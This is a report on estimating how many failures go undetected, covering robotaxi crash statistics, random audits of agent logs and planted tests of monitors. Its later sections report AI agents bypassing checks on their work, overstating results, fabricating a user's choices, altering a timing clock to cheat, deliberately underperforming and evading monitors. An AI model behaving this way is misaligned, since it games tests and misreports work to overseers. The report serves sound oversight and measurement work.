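They preferred the lower figure because two organisations had interviewed refugees separately and over similar areas. But even a moderate positive link between the two organisations' lists would raise that figure to about 12,900. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers should not publish an estimate if they can't justify an assumption from what they know about the lists.

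### Failures that cannot reach any list

The original example could also have included 100 crashes that had no chance of reaching either list. Perhaps the contacts were too light for the robotaxi's software to flag, and the owners of the other cars never found out what had hit them. List A would still have 120 crashes and list B 90, with 60 on both. The estimate would stay at 180, but the true total would be 280.

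Capture-recapture estimates how many failures the lists happened to miss, but leaves out those they could never have caught. This is its central weakness for unwitnessed failures. Collecting more data of the same kind won't expose the undercount, and a third list helps only if it can catch some of the failures that the first two could not.

OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, so the formula would estimate that the monitor missed no failures. For example, if the monitor had flagged 100 real failures and employees had reported 20 of them, the estimated total would be 100 × 20 ÷ 20 = 100. The estimate would be the same no matter how many other failures neither the monitor nor the employees could recognise.

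If the lists are independent or positively linked, and the matching is accurate, a capture-recapture estimate is best treated as a minimum. A minimum can still be useful. A regulator that has 120 reports and learns there were at least 180 crashes knows it is missing at least a third of them.

### Scaling up from serious crashes

Because people rarely miss serious crashes, counts of them can serve as a baseline for estimating how many crashes go unreported. Blincoe and colleagues estimated how many US crashes and injuries in 2019 never appeared in a police report.

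| Outcome | Share not reported to the police |
|---|---|
| Crashes with property damage only | 59.7% |
| Crashes with injuries | 31.9% |
| Fatal crashes | 0% |
| People with minor injuries | 33.9% |
| People with moderate injuries | 27.2% |
| People with serious injuries | 6.3% |
| People with severe or critical injuries | 0% |

These figures are less precise than they look. They come from applying older reporting rates to newer police counts. The rates are based largely on interviews in 2009 and 2010 with about 2,300 households that had recently had a crash. The survey alone suggested that police didn't know about 36 per cent of damaged vehicles in which nobody was hurt. The final figure for property damage is much higher because insurers' records contained many more claims than the survey implied. Some of the missing crashes also never had to be reported, since the damage threshold for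 reporting ranges from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. The pattern is still clear enough to support the idea of an anchor.

The calculation borrows the ratio of minor to serious crashes from a fleet with good records:

expected minor crashes = serious crashes × (minor ÷ serious in the well-recorded fleet)

Suppose a robotaxi fleet with good sensors has 20 crashes in which an airbag deployed and 200 minor ones. Another fleet also has 20 airbag crashes but reports only 40 minor ones. At the first fleet's ratio of ten minor crashes to each airbag crash, the second should have had about 200 minor crashes, so 160 appear to be missing. Because each fleet had only 20 airbag crashes, the ratio is uncertain, and the number missing could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 340.

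The two fleets also need to have a similar mix of crashes. A fleet that mostly uses fast suburban roads will have fewer scrapes for each airbag deployment than one that often drives close to parked vans. The ratio varies even within one company. Waymo's figures to June 2026 show 1.9 injury crashes for each airbag crash in Phoenix and 3.1 in Los Angeles. Anyone who applied the Los Angeles ratio to Phoenix would conclude that 39 per cent of its injury crashes were missing, although the same company detects and reports crashes in both cities.

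Part of that difference is probably due to chance, since the two cities had only about 28 and 19 airbag crashes. But Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, which are based on far more crashes, also vary from 1.4 in Austin to 3.5 in San Francisco.

Better driving also changes the ratio of all injury crashes to serious ones. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, three of which caused a serious injury or death. That is a ratio of about 61 to one, compared with about 18 to one in the human benchmark. Three crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's ratio precisely, but a system that is especially good at avoiding serious crashes will have more minor ones for each serious one.

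*Where ADS Crashes Differ* found other reasons not to apply a ratio from human drivers to driverless vehicles. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was between a fifth and just over half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. Many robotaxis also had no occupants who could be injured. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was injured in 14 per cent of those involving an empty driverless vehicle and 44 per cent of those involving one with passengers.

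Towing is a poor benchmark for estimating unreported robotaxi crashes because operators send a truck for any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. The federal reports include 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Airbag deployment is a better benchmark because it depends on physical conditions in the crash and not on how a company runs its fleet.

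Even serious crashes may be missing from the records for Level 2 cars. Two deaths in Philadelphia were nearly missed when Ford took a month to learn of them. For AI agents, no type of failure is yet recorded reliably enough to use as a basis for estimating the rest. Google's models broke into three companies' systems without Google knowing, so a serious agent failure can go as unnoticed as a trivial one.

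### Allowing for late reports

Recent months nearly always look safer than they were because some reports haven't arrived. If past months show how quickly reports usually come in, a researcher can correct for this:

estimated final count = reports so far ÷ share that has usually arrived by now

Suppose a researcher looks at one company's crashes at the end of December.

| Month of crash | Reports so far | Share that has usually arrived | Estimated final count |
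|---|---|---|---|
| September | 95 | 95% | 100 |
| October | 76 | 80% | 95 |
| November | 45 | 50% | 90 |

The raw counts suggest that crashes fell by more than half in two months. After the correction, the fall is only 10 per cent.

To work out the usual shares, the researcher needs to know when each report arrived. NHTSA's public files give the month of each crash and the month the company first reported it, which is precise enough for this purpose. The researcher should count each crash once, so that updates to old reports aren't mistaken for crashes reported late. Treating serious and minor crashes separately also helps, because the monthly reports for minor crashes arrive later than the five-day reports for serious ones.

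The correction fails when the delays change. If the company fixed its data system and filed 80 per cent of November's reports by the end of December, it would have 72 on file. Dividing by the old share of 50 per cent would give 144 crashes instead of 90, a false surge. A backlog makes the estimate too low. Before Tesla began searching its older data for missed crashes, a researcher would have thought its earlier months were complete and set the usual shares too high.

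Counts for very recent months are also hard to correct, because a small difference in the number of reports received changes the estimate a lot. If only a tenth of reports have usually arrived by that point, five reports give an estimate of 50 crashes and eight give 80.

The main limitation of delay correction is that it only accounts for reports that will eventually arrive. If another 30 crashes happened in September and the company never learns of them, the corrected figure will still be 100. Delay correction therefore solves a different problem from capture-recapture, and a researcher may need both.

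### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Unreported crashes strongly affect comparisons of robotaxi and human driver safety. Robotaxi operators report many minor contacts, whereas a human driver's crash usually enters the comparison only if the police file a report. Suppose robotaxis and human drivers each have ten property-damage-only crashes per million miles. The operator reports all ten, but only about four of the human drivers' crashes reach police records, so an unadjusted comparison makes the robotaxis look 2.5 times as dangerous.

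*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes how IIHS decided which robotaxi crashes were too minor to compare with police records. The three researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways.

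Their counts show how much the choice of method matters. The last row in this table is their result, and the first two are rough calculations from their figures and those of Blincoe and colleagues.

| Method | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.4 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| Add the estimated unreported human crashes | 7.4 | 9.1 | 18% lower |
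| Remove robotaxi crashes that people wouldn't report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Teoh and colleagues object to adding unreported human crashes because doing so assumes that those crashes resemble the minor contacts in robotaxi reports. The objection is persuasive, since Waymo estimates that 41 per cent of its reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph, and a driver could easily forget or never notice such a bump. The 18 per cent in the table therefore probably understates the difference.

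Removing crashes also has a weakness, because someone has to judge each one. Signs of police involvement supported the researchers' ranking, appearing in 68 per cent of the crashes they had marked as reportable, 42 per cent of the doubtful ones and 16 per cent of the rest. But the accounts come from the operators, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that this can mislead a reader. Data on the point of contact identified the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, while a language model that read the operators' accounts did so in only seven of them.

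In the same paper, the language model classified 27 per cent of crashes as ones people would or might report to the police, compared with 22 per cent for the IIHS researchers. When the operator had named a police agency elsewhere on the form but the account didn't mention the police, the model classified 46 per cent of the crashes as not reportable. Judgments based only on the accounts may therefore remove too many crashes and make the robotaxis look safer than they are. Teoh and colleagues also say that reading every account won't be practical as fleets grow.

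A better way to limit the problem is to compare only outcomes that people usually report. Waymo now does this on its safety website, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, 82 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment and 82 per cent fewer with any injury.

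Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes only in the human rate for crashes causing any injury. Following Blincoe and colleagues, it assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it divides the police count by 0.68. The adjusted human rate is 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, which is 82 per cent lower. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would be about 74 per cent lower. Even a large error in the adjustment would therefore leave a big difference.

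Waymo does not adjust airbag and serious-injury crashes for underreporting, because it knows of no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. Human drivers probably fail to report some of them, which would make the comparison slightly unfair to Waymo. Waymo no longer displays its figures for police-reported crashes of all severities, though they can still be downloaded. Waymo (2025) explained that California's police records systematically leave out property-damage crashes, which makes the state hard to compare with others.

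All these results have limitations. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates, and that it can't easily calculate a margin of error for the adjustment. It also supplied the crash reports and mileage itself. Teoh and colleagues add that their findings apply only to Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough mileage. Their results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

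Empty vehicles are a more specific problem for injury comparisons. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved an empty vehicle, and those caused injuries less often. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Since crashes that deployed airbags fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference in injuries.

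### Insurance claims as a check

Insurance claims offer a partly independent check because the person seeking compensation files them. The owner of a scraped parked car may file a claim even if the police never came and the robotaxi's software did not detect the contact.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study, which found that the driverless cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent against the newest human-driven cars, which have more safety features.

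This agreement makes it less likely that gaps in police records created Waymo's advantage. But claims depend partly on who was to blame. Robotaxis are usually the vehicle that gets hit, so they would attract fewer claims than human drivers even if they were in the same number of crashes. Some victims don't bother to claim for a scratch, and a victim who can't identify the robotaxi can't claim against its operator. Waymo also took part in the research, which therefore isn't fully independent.

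Claims would be more useful if researchers could match them individually to the federal reports. A claim for a reportable crash that the operator never reported would be direct evidence of underreporting, and researchers could use the overlap between the lists to make a capture-recapture estimate. Insurers and operators would have to share confidential records.

### Which lists exist, and which agents would need

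Several lists of robotaxi failures already exist, but some depend on the same company for their data. Most of the useful records of agent failures are private, or nobody has assembled them.

| List | Who starts the record | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reports under the General Order | Robotaxi operator | Contacts the operator doesn't detect |
| California's state crash reports | The same operator | Mostly the same contacts |
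| Police reports | Drivers, victims or officers | Minor damage |
| Insurance claims | People seeking compensation | Victims who can't identify the vehicle |
| An AI provider's logs and monitor alerts | AI provider | Failures that look like normal work |
| Customer support tickets | Business or person using the agent | Harm the customer hasn't noticed |
| Third-party complaints | Outsiders the agent affected | Harm that nobody connects to an agent |

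Police reports and insurance claims would be the most informative additions to the federal data on robotaxis. Comparing California's reports with the federal ones would make each set look more complete than it is, because the same operators file both.

Press-based collections could add a few cases that the operators missed, but they define failure differently. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used the AI Incident Database to calculate 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles. The paper warns against comparing this with the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the database includes near misses and software faults, and because the calculation divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

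An AI provider could try capture-recapture on its own agents. Suppose its monitor flags 50 real failures in a month, customers' tickets describe 40, and 10 are on both lists. The estimate is 200 failures, of which 120 are on neither list. But if staff search the logs after every ticket and add the failures they find to the monitor's list, that list grows to 80 and includes all 40 failures from the tickets. The estimate then falls to 80, which implies that no failures are missing, only because staff copied one list into the other. The provider should therefore save the monitor's list before anyone investigates the tickets.

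Anyone comparing logs with support tickets has to decide what counts as one failure. If an agent wrongly merges customer records overnight, the logs might show one bad job while the tickets show 300 complaints about lost parcels. Counting each wrongly merged customer as one failure would make the two lists comparable, if both include the customer's record number. Complaints from outsiders are harder to match because a website owner who sees strange requests may not know which company's agent sent them.

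Some of those 300 customers may never order again, so they will have no lost parcel to report. If the monitor also fails to flag the merge, their records will stay wrong and won't appear on any of these lists. The company would need something like a random audit of finished jobs to find these errors.

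## Estimating missed failures with audits and planted tests

An auditor who compares randomly chosen customer records with the log can find a wrong merge that no monitor flagged and no customer noticed. The auditor can therefore use the sample to estimate how many failures every other method has missed. But an audit can only find failures that left a trace. If a merge overwrote a customer's address and nobody kept the old one, the auditor will see an ordinary record and pass it.

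### Checking runs that nobody flagged

Suppose a company's monitoring confirmed 200 failures in a month, and another 100,000 runs raised no alert. Reviewers choose 1,000 of the unflagged runs at random, read each log closely and find three failures. Scaling up gives:

missed failures = unflagged runs × failures found ÷ runs checked = 100,000 × 3 ÷ 1,000 = 300

The company therefore had about 500 failures, and the monitor's recall was about 200 ÷ 500, or 40 per cent.

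Chance has a large effect on a count as small as three. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 60 to 870 missed failures, which puts recall between 19 and 76 per cent. Even this wide range is enough to reject a claim that the monitor catches nearly everything. If reviewers checked 10,000 runs and found 30 failures, the estimate would still be 300, but the interval would narrow to roughly 200 to 430, and recall to between 32 and 50 per cent. At ten minutes a run, the small audit takes about 170 hours and the large one about 1,700.

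A random audit is a poor way to find any particular failure. If one overnight job wrongly merged 300 pairs of customer records, a sample of 1,000 jobs out of 100,000 would have only a 1 per cent chance of including that job. Sampling individual changes to records would work better. If agents made 500,000 changes that month, including the 300 bad merges, a random sample of 1,000 changes would have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one of the bad merges.

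### When an audit finds nothing

Finding no failures in 1,000 runs doesn't mean there are none in the other 99,000. If a share p of runs are failures, the chance of seeing none in n random runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers check a random sample of n unflagged runs and find no failures, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate among unflagged runs is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.3 per cent, or about 300 missed failures in 100,000 runs. A company that had confirmed 200 failures through monitoring could therefore have a recall as low as 40 per cent (200 of 500 failures). To lower the limit to 30 missed failures, reviewers would have to check 10,000 runs and find no failures.

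*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows how this can make a safety improvement impossible to confirm. A small sample was enough to tell that failures were rare both in a base model and in a version with extra training on secure examples, but the researchers needed a much larger sample to tell whether the training had made failures rarer.

Companies may also check the results every week and stop when the results look good, which makes an ordinary 95 per cent interval unreliable. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that stay valid however often companies check.

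### Mistakes by the reviewers

Reviewers miss failures too. If they catch only three quarters of the failures in the logs they read, the estimate of 300 should rise:

corrected estimate = 300 ÷ 0.75 = 400

The monitor's recall then falls to 200 ÷ 600, or 33 per cent, if staff recognised every real failure among the alerts. If they also overlooked a quarter of the failures among the alerts, the monitor flagged about 267 of 667 failures. Its recall would still be 40 per cent, but the company would know about only 30 per cent of the failures.

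An auditor can measure how much reviewers miss by mixing known failures into the sample without telling the reviewers which runs they are. If reviewers catch 30 out of 40, their catch rate is about 75 per cent.

Reviewers can also mistake a harmless run for a failure. An error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about one false find in this audit, which has only three finds. A second person should therefore check every find, which takes little time when there are so few. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a search for rare events, such as an agent deleting a database, should aim to miss as little as possible, since people can easily check the few flagged cases by hand.

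Using a language model as the reviewer would make larger audits affordable, but its error rates need measuring first. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) initially assumed that an AI judge would catch 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless runs. When Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 55 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of harmless runs. It caught all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18 per cent of cases in which an agent had absorbed corrupted information.

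In an audit of 1,000 runs, a judge like this would raise about 50 false alarms for people to dismiss. If they confirmed three real failures among the runs it flagged, dividing by the assumed catch rate would give an estimate of about 330 missed failures in the 100,000 runs. Dividing by the measured catch rate would give about 550.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a way to correct for both kinds of error by combining many cheap AI judgments with a small number of expert ones. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a company should measure them again for each new or changed agent.

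### Sampling risky runs more heavily

With a simple random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on routine work. A company can instead check a larger share of its risky runs, as long as every run has a known chance of selection. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests deciding how closely to watch an agent based on how much harm a failure could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has. The same criteria would work for choosing an audit sample. The overnight merge would count as risky because it overwrites data.

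Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 unflagged runs are risky. Reviewers check 400 of those and 600 of the 90,000 routine ones.

| Group | Runs | Checked | Failures found | Runs each checked run represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 400 | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| Routine | 90,000 | 600 | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 9 | | 350 |

Without the weights, nine failures in 1,000 runs would give an estimate of 900 in all, which is far too high because risky runs are overrepresented in the sample. The weighted estimate of 150 failures among routine runs is very uncertain because it comes from a single failure.

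The estimate can be valid even if the grouping is inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's outputs by how confident the model was in them. Even if that confidence is badly calibrated, sampling randomly within each group and weighting by group size gives a sound estimate. A poor grouping just saves little effort. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which simulated audits of coding agents, concentrating on tasks where AI judges disagreed gave an interval 15.0 percentage points wide, compared with 14.9 for plain random sampling. Weighted sampling is most useful when the company has good reason to think one group fails much more often or does much more harm.

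### What audits found in hospitals

Hospitals have long had a similar problem, because an injury caused by treatment can look like part of the patient's illness. *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding such injuries in the same 795 randomly chosen patient records from three large US hospitals. With the Global Trigger Tool, reviewers searched each record for clues, such as an abnormal test result or an order for an antidote, and investigated any they found. A doctor then confirmed the result.

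| Method | Injuries found | Share of all 393 found |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | 354 | 90% |
| Automated screening of discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 | 1% |

The voluntary reports included none of the eight fatal injuries. At one hospital, a separate team also went through everything on file about the same patients, including their earlier medical history. Measured against that fuller check, record review identified 95 per cent of injured patients, automated screening 6 per cent and voluntary reporting none.

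The exact percentages may be unreliable. The three counts add up to exactly 393, so the researchers may have credited each injury to only one method even if several found it. The definition also included unpreventable injuries, which staff may have seen no reason to report. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the record review method, partly funded the research, and all the researchers had ties to the institute. But a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, similarly found that voluntary reporting finds about 4 per cent of the injuries that this kind of record review finds.

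Record review missed injuries too. Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care directly find more injuries, because staff don't write everything down. Reviewers also disagree with one another. The Estonian study cites another review in which reviewers agreed on 83 to 94 per cent of judgments. Their average kappa was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

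These percentages can't be applied to AI agents, but they show how little voluntary reporting may catch even when trained professionals are present.

A hospital can also make the audit permanent. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital where reviewers read 20 random records every month for four years, 960 in total. The workload is manageable, and such a small sample works because injuries are common. In the US hospitals, a third of admissions involved at least one injury, so 20 records would include six or seven such admissions. But if an agent fails in 0.3 per cent of unflagged runs, reviewing 20 runs a month would find less than one failure a year on average.

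### What audits of agent logs have found

Audits of agent logs usually use a language model to search for failures, and people then check some of what it flags. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and Transluce's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against detailed written criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every verdict of severe misconduct. In 1.9 per cent of the public sessions, the agent had seriously weakened or bypassed a check on its work, and in 1.8 per cent it had seriously overstated what it had done.

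In one session, an agent was supposed to interview its user about design choices, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. The user found out only after seeing the results, and asked why there had been no questions.

Almost half of the severe cases of bypassed checks came from one user, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules. An ordinary confidence interval would therefore be too narrow, because it is calculated as if each session were independent. The true rates may also be higher than the audit found. Transluce designed its checks mainly to avoid false accusations, and had trouble catching agents that misled users by omission. The audit also excluded honest mistakes from the severe category, so the overnight merge would not have qualified.

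*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares agents on standard tests, used language models to search 1,634 transcripts. It found failures that test scores had hidden, including agents that used the wrong credit card to book a flight. A test gives a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. But the researchers manually checked only the transcripts that the models had flagged. That check measures precision. To estimate recall, they would also have needed to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

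METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts for testing monitors, gives a better idea of what unflagged runs can contain. METR labelled 8,229 runs as presumed harmless because it had found nothing suspicious in them, but nobody had read them closely. Based on the runs that people reviewed, it expects about 6 per cent of these labels to be wrong. That would be about 490 runs, almost three times the 171 unprompted examples of unwanted behaviour that reviewers confirmed. Some of the behaviours are mild, such as writing a known answer directly into a program. METR also warns that, because of how it selected the runs, they can't be used to estimate how common such behaviours are in general.

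### Planting failures on purpose

When real failures are very rare, an audit may need to cover tens of thousands of runs to find enough of them. A company can instead plant test failures and count how many its monitoring catches. Suppose it plants 50 and finds 30, so its recall on them is 60 per cent. If it also found 120 real failures in the same period, the estimated total is:

real failures = real failures found ÷ share of planted failures found = 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200

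The arithmetic is the same as in capture-recapture, with planted failures in place of marked fish. With only 50 planted failures, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 74 per cent, so the total could be between about 160 and 270.

Planted failures have to be harmless. A wrong merge in the live database could send a real customer's parcels to a stranger, so the company should use invented customers with addresses it controls. It could also add an altered copy of a log to the monitor's queue without running anything. This is safer, but it tests only whether the monitor and reviewers notice a failure, not whether the live system would have recorded it.

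The company also needs a list of every planted failure so that it can remove them from its records. If it left them in, the company in the example would count 150 real failures instead of 120, and staff might report an invented incident to a regulator or shut down a working agent. The monitor and reviewers must not be able to see the list. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), the software that inserts faults into agent systems records each one in a separate file and never in the log the detector reads.

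Researchers also have to check that each planted failure happened. *AgentSpy* (2026), which tests a tool for observing agents, hid malicious instructions in 25 runs, but the agent carried them out in only 18. The tool detected 14 of those 18, a recall of 78 per cent, and raised no alerts in the other seven runs or in 25 clean ones. Dividing by all 25 would have wrongly counted the seven runs without an attack as misses and lowered the recall to 56 per cent. With only 18 cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 52 to 94 per cent.

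### When planted failures mislead

The estimate of 200 real failures assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching planted and real ones. If it catches 60 per cent of planted failures but only 30 per cent of real ones, the 120 real failures it caught imply a total of 400. Planted failures are often easier to catch because people can only plant failures they have thought of, and they tend to think of the same kinds when they design the monitor.

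Dubey's experiments with small AI models suggest that monitors can be much worse at catching natural failures than planted ones. The main monitor caught between 48 and 100 per cent of planted loops, in which an agent repeats the same step, depending on the dataset. Dubey then collected 11 natural failures from 30 runs. The monitors rated these as no more suspicious than healthy runs, and caught only one of the three in which an agent had made up a count. In seven others, the agent had stopped without an answer, and a five-line program that checked for a missing answer caught all seven. Eleven failures are too few to estimate recall reliably, but they are a good reason not to rely on planted results alone.

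Measured recall also depends on the mix of planted failures. Dubey's monitor caught at most 20 per cent of cases in which an agent received the wrong document. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of loops and 10 per cent of wrong documents. A test with 40 loops and 10 wrong documents would give a recall of 74 per cent, while one with 10 loops and 40 wrong documents would give 26 per cent. A company could get whatever figure it wanted between 10 and 90 per cent by choosing the mix.

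Tests that use failures with error messages are particularly likely to overstate how well a monitor works. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested a monitor that steps in after an error. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error message, the monitor failed to act in 224 of 324 runs.

Planted failures can be harder than real ones, too. *DataTrace* (2026) tested whether AI models could find the cause of faults in data systems, using 258 planted faults and ten real incidents. The real incidents were almost all logic errors with no visible symptoms, and none was of the same type as a planted fault. Yet GPT-5 identified the right cause in 70 per cent of its attempts at the real incidents and 43 per cent of its attempts at the planted faults. Finding the cause of a known fault differs from noticing a fault, but the result shows that nobody should assume planted tests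 err in a particular direction.

A test also needs clean runs for comparison, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every planted failure. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), researchers planted one error in each of 100 sets of financial documents and left another 20 sets clean. The monitor's results for the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, so an alert on a faulty set was not evidence that the monitor had detected the error.

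*CatchBench* (2026) sets useful conditions for planted faults. Each fault must match a documented kind of failure, and a trivial check must not detect it. Runs with and without the fault must otherwise look alike, the labels must not depend on the detector under test, and people must confirm that the fault is real. A company could also plant copies of the failures that its random audits find, since those are real cases that its monitor missed.

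When METR tested its own monitors with the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of harmless runs, the best ones caught 87 per cent of runs in which an agent cheated and 78 per cent of those in which it deliberately underperformed. METR warns that these results may overstate how well monitors would work in practice, because most of the underperforming agents had been told to underperform and were often obvious about it. The monitors also missed some blatant cheating. One agent was supposed to make a program faster but altered the clock that measured its speed, and the monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10.

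### Figures a company could publish

A company could publish the results of its monitoring and audits without releasing private logs. The table shows a minimum set of results to publish, using values from the first example and some other invented values.

| Figure | Example for one month |
|---|---|
| Runs | 104,000 |
| Share logged | 102,000 runs, or 98% |
| Share reviewed | All 2,000 flagged runs and a random 1% of the 100,000 unflagged ones |
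| Audit findings | 3 failures in 1,000 unflagged runs; reviewers catch about 75% of known failures |
| Estimated recall | 40% (95% interval 19% to 76%), or 33% (15% to 71%) after correcting the audit for reviewer error |
| Delay from event to detection | Monitoring found 150 of an estimated 500 failures within a day and 200 within 30 days |

The share of runs that are logged matters because an audit can't cover the 2,000 runs without logs. If those runs failed as often as the logged ones, they would add only about ten failures. But a crash that stops an agent may also stop its logging, so the true number could be much higher.

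Companies should report delay as a share of all estimated failures, because an average delay would cover only failures that came to light, as the AI Incident Database's reporting lag does. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working agent system, reports that the longest delays in its data are unknown for this reason.

Companies would have to define a run and a failure in the same way for their figures to be comparable. A company that counts each tool call as a run will report a much lower failure rate than one that counts whole jobs. An outside auditor should also draw the random sample, because a company that chose its own could leave out the runs most likely to embarrass it. Regulators or large customers would probably have to require these figures from every company, since one that volunteers that it detects 40 per cent of its failures will look worse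 than a competitor that has never measured this.
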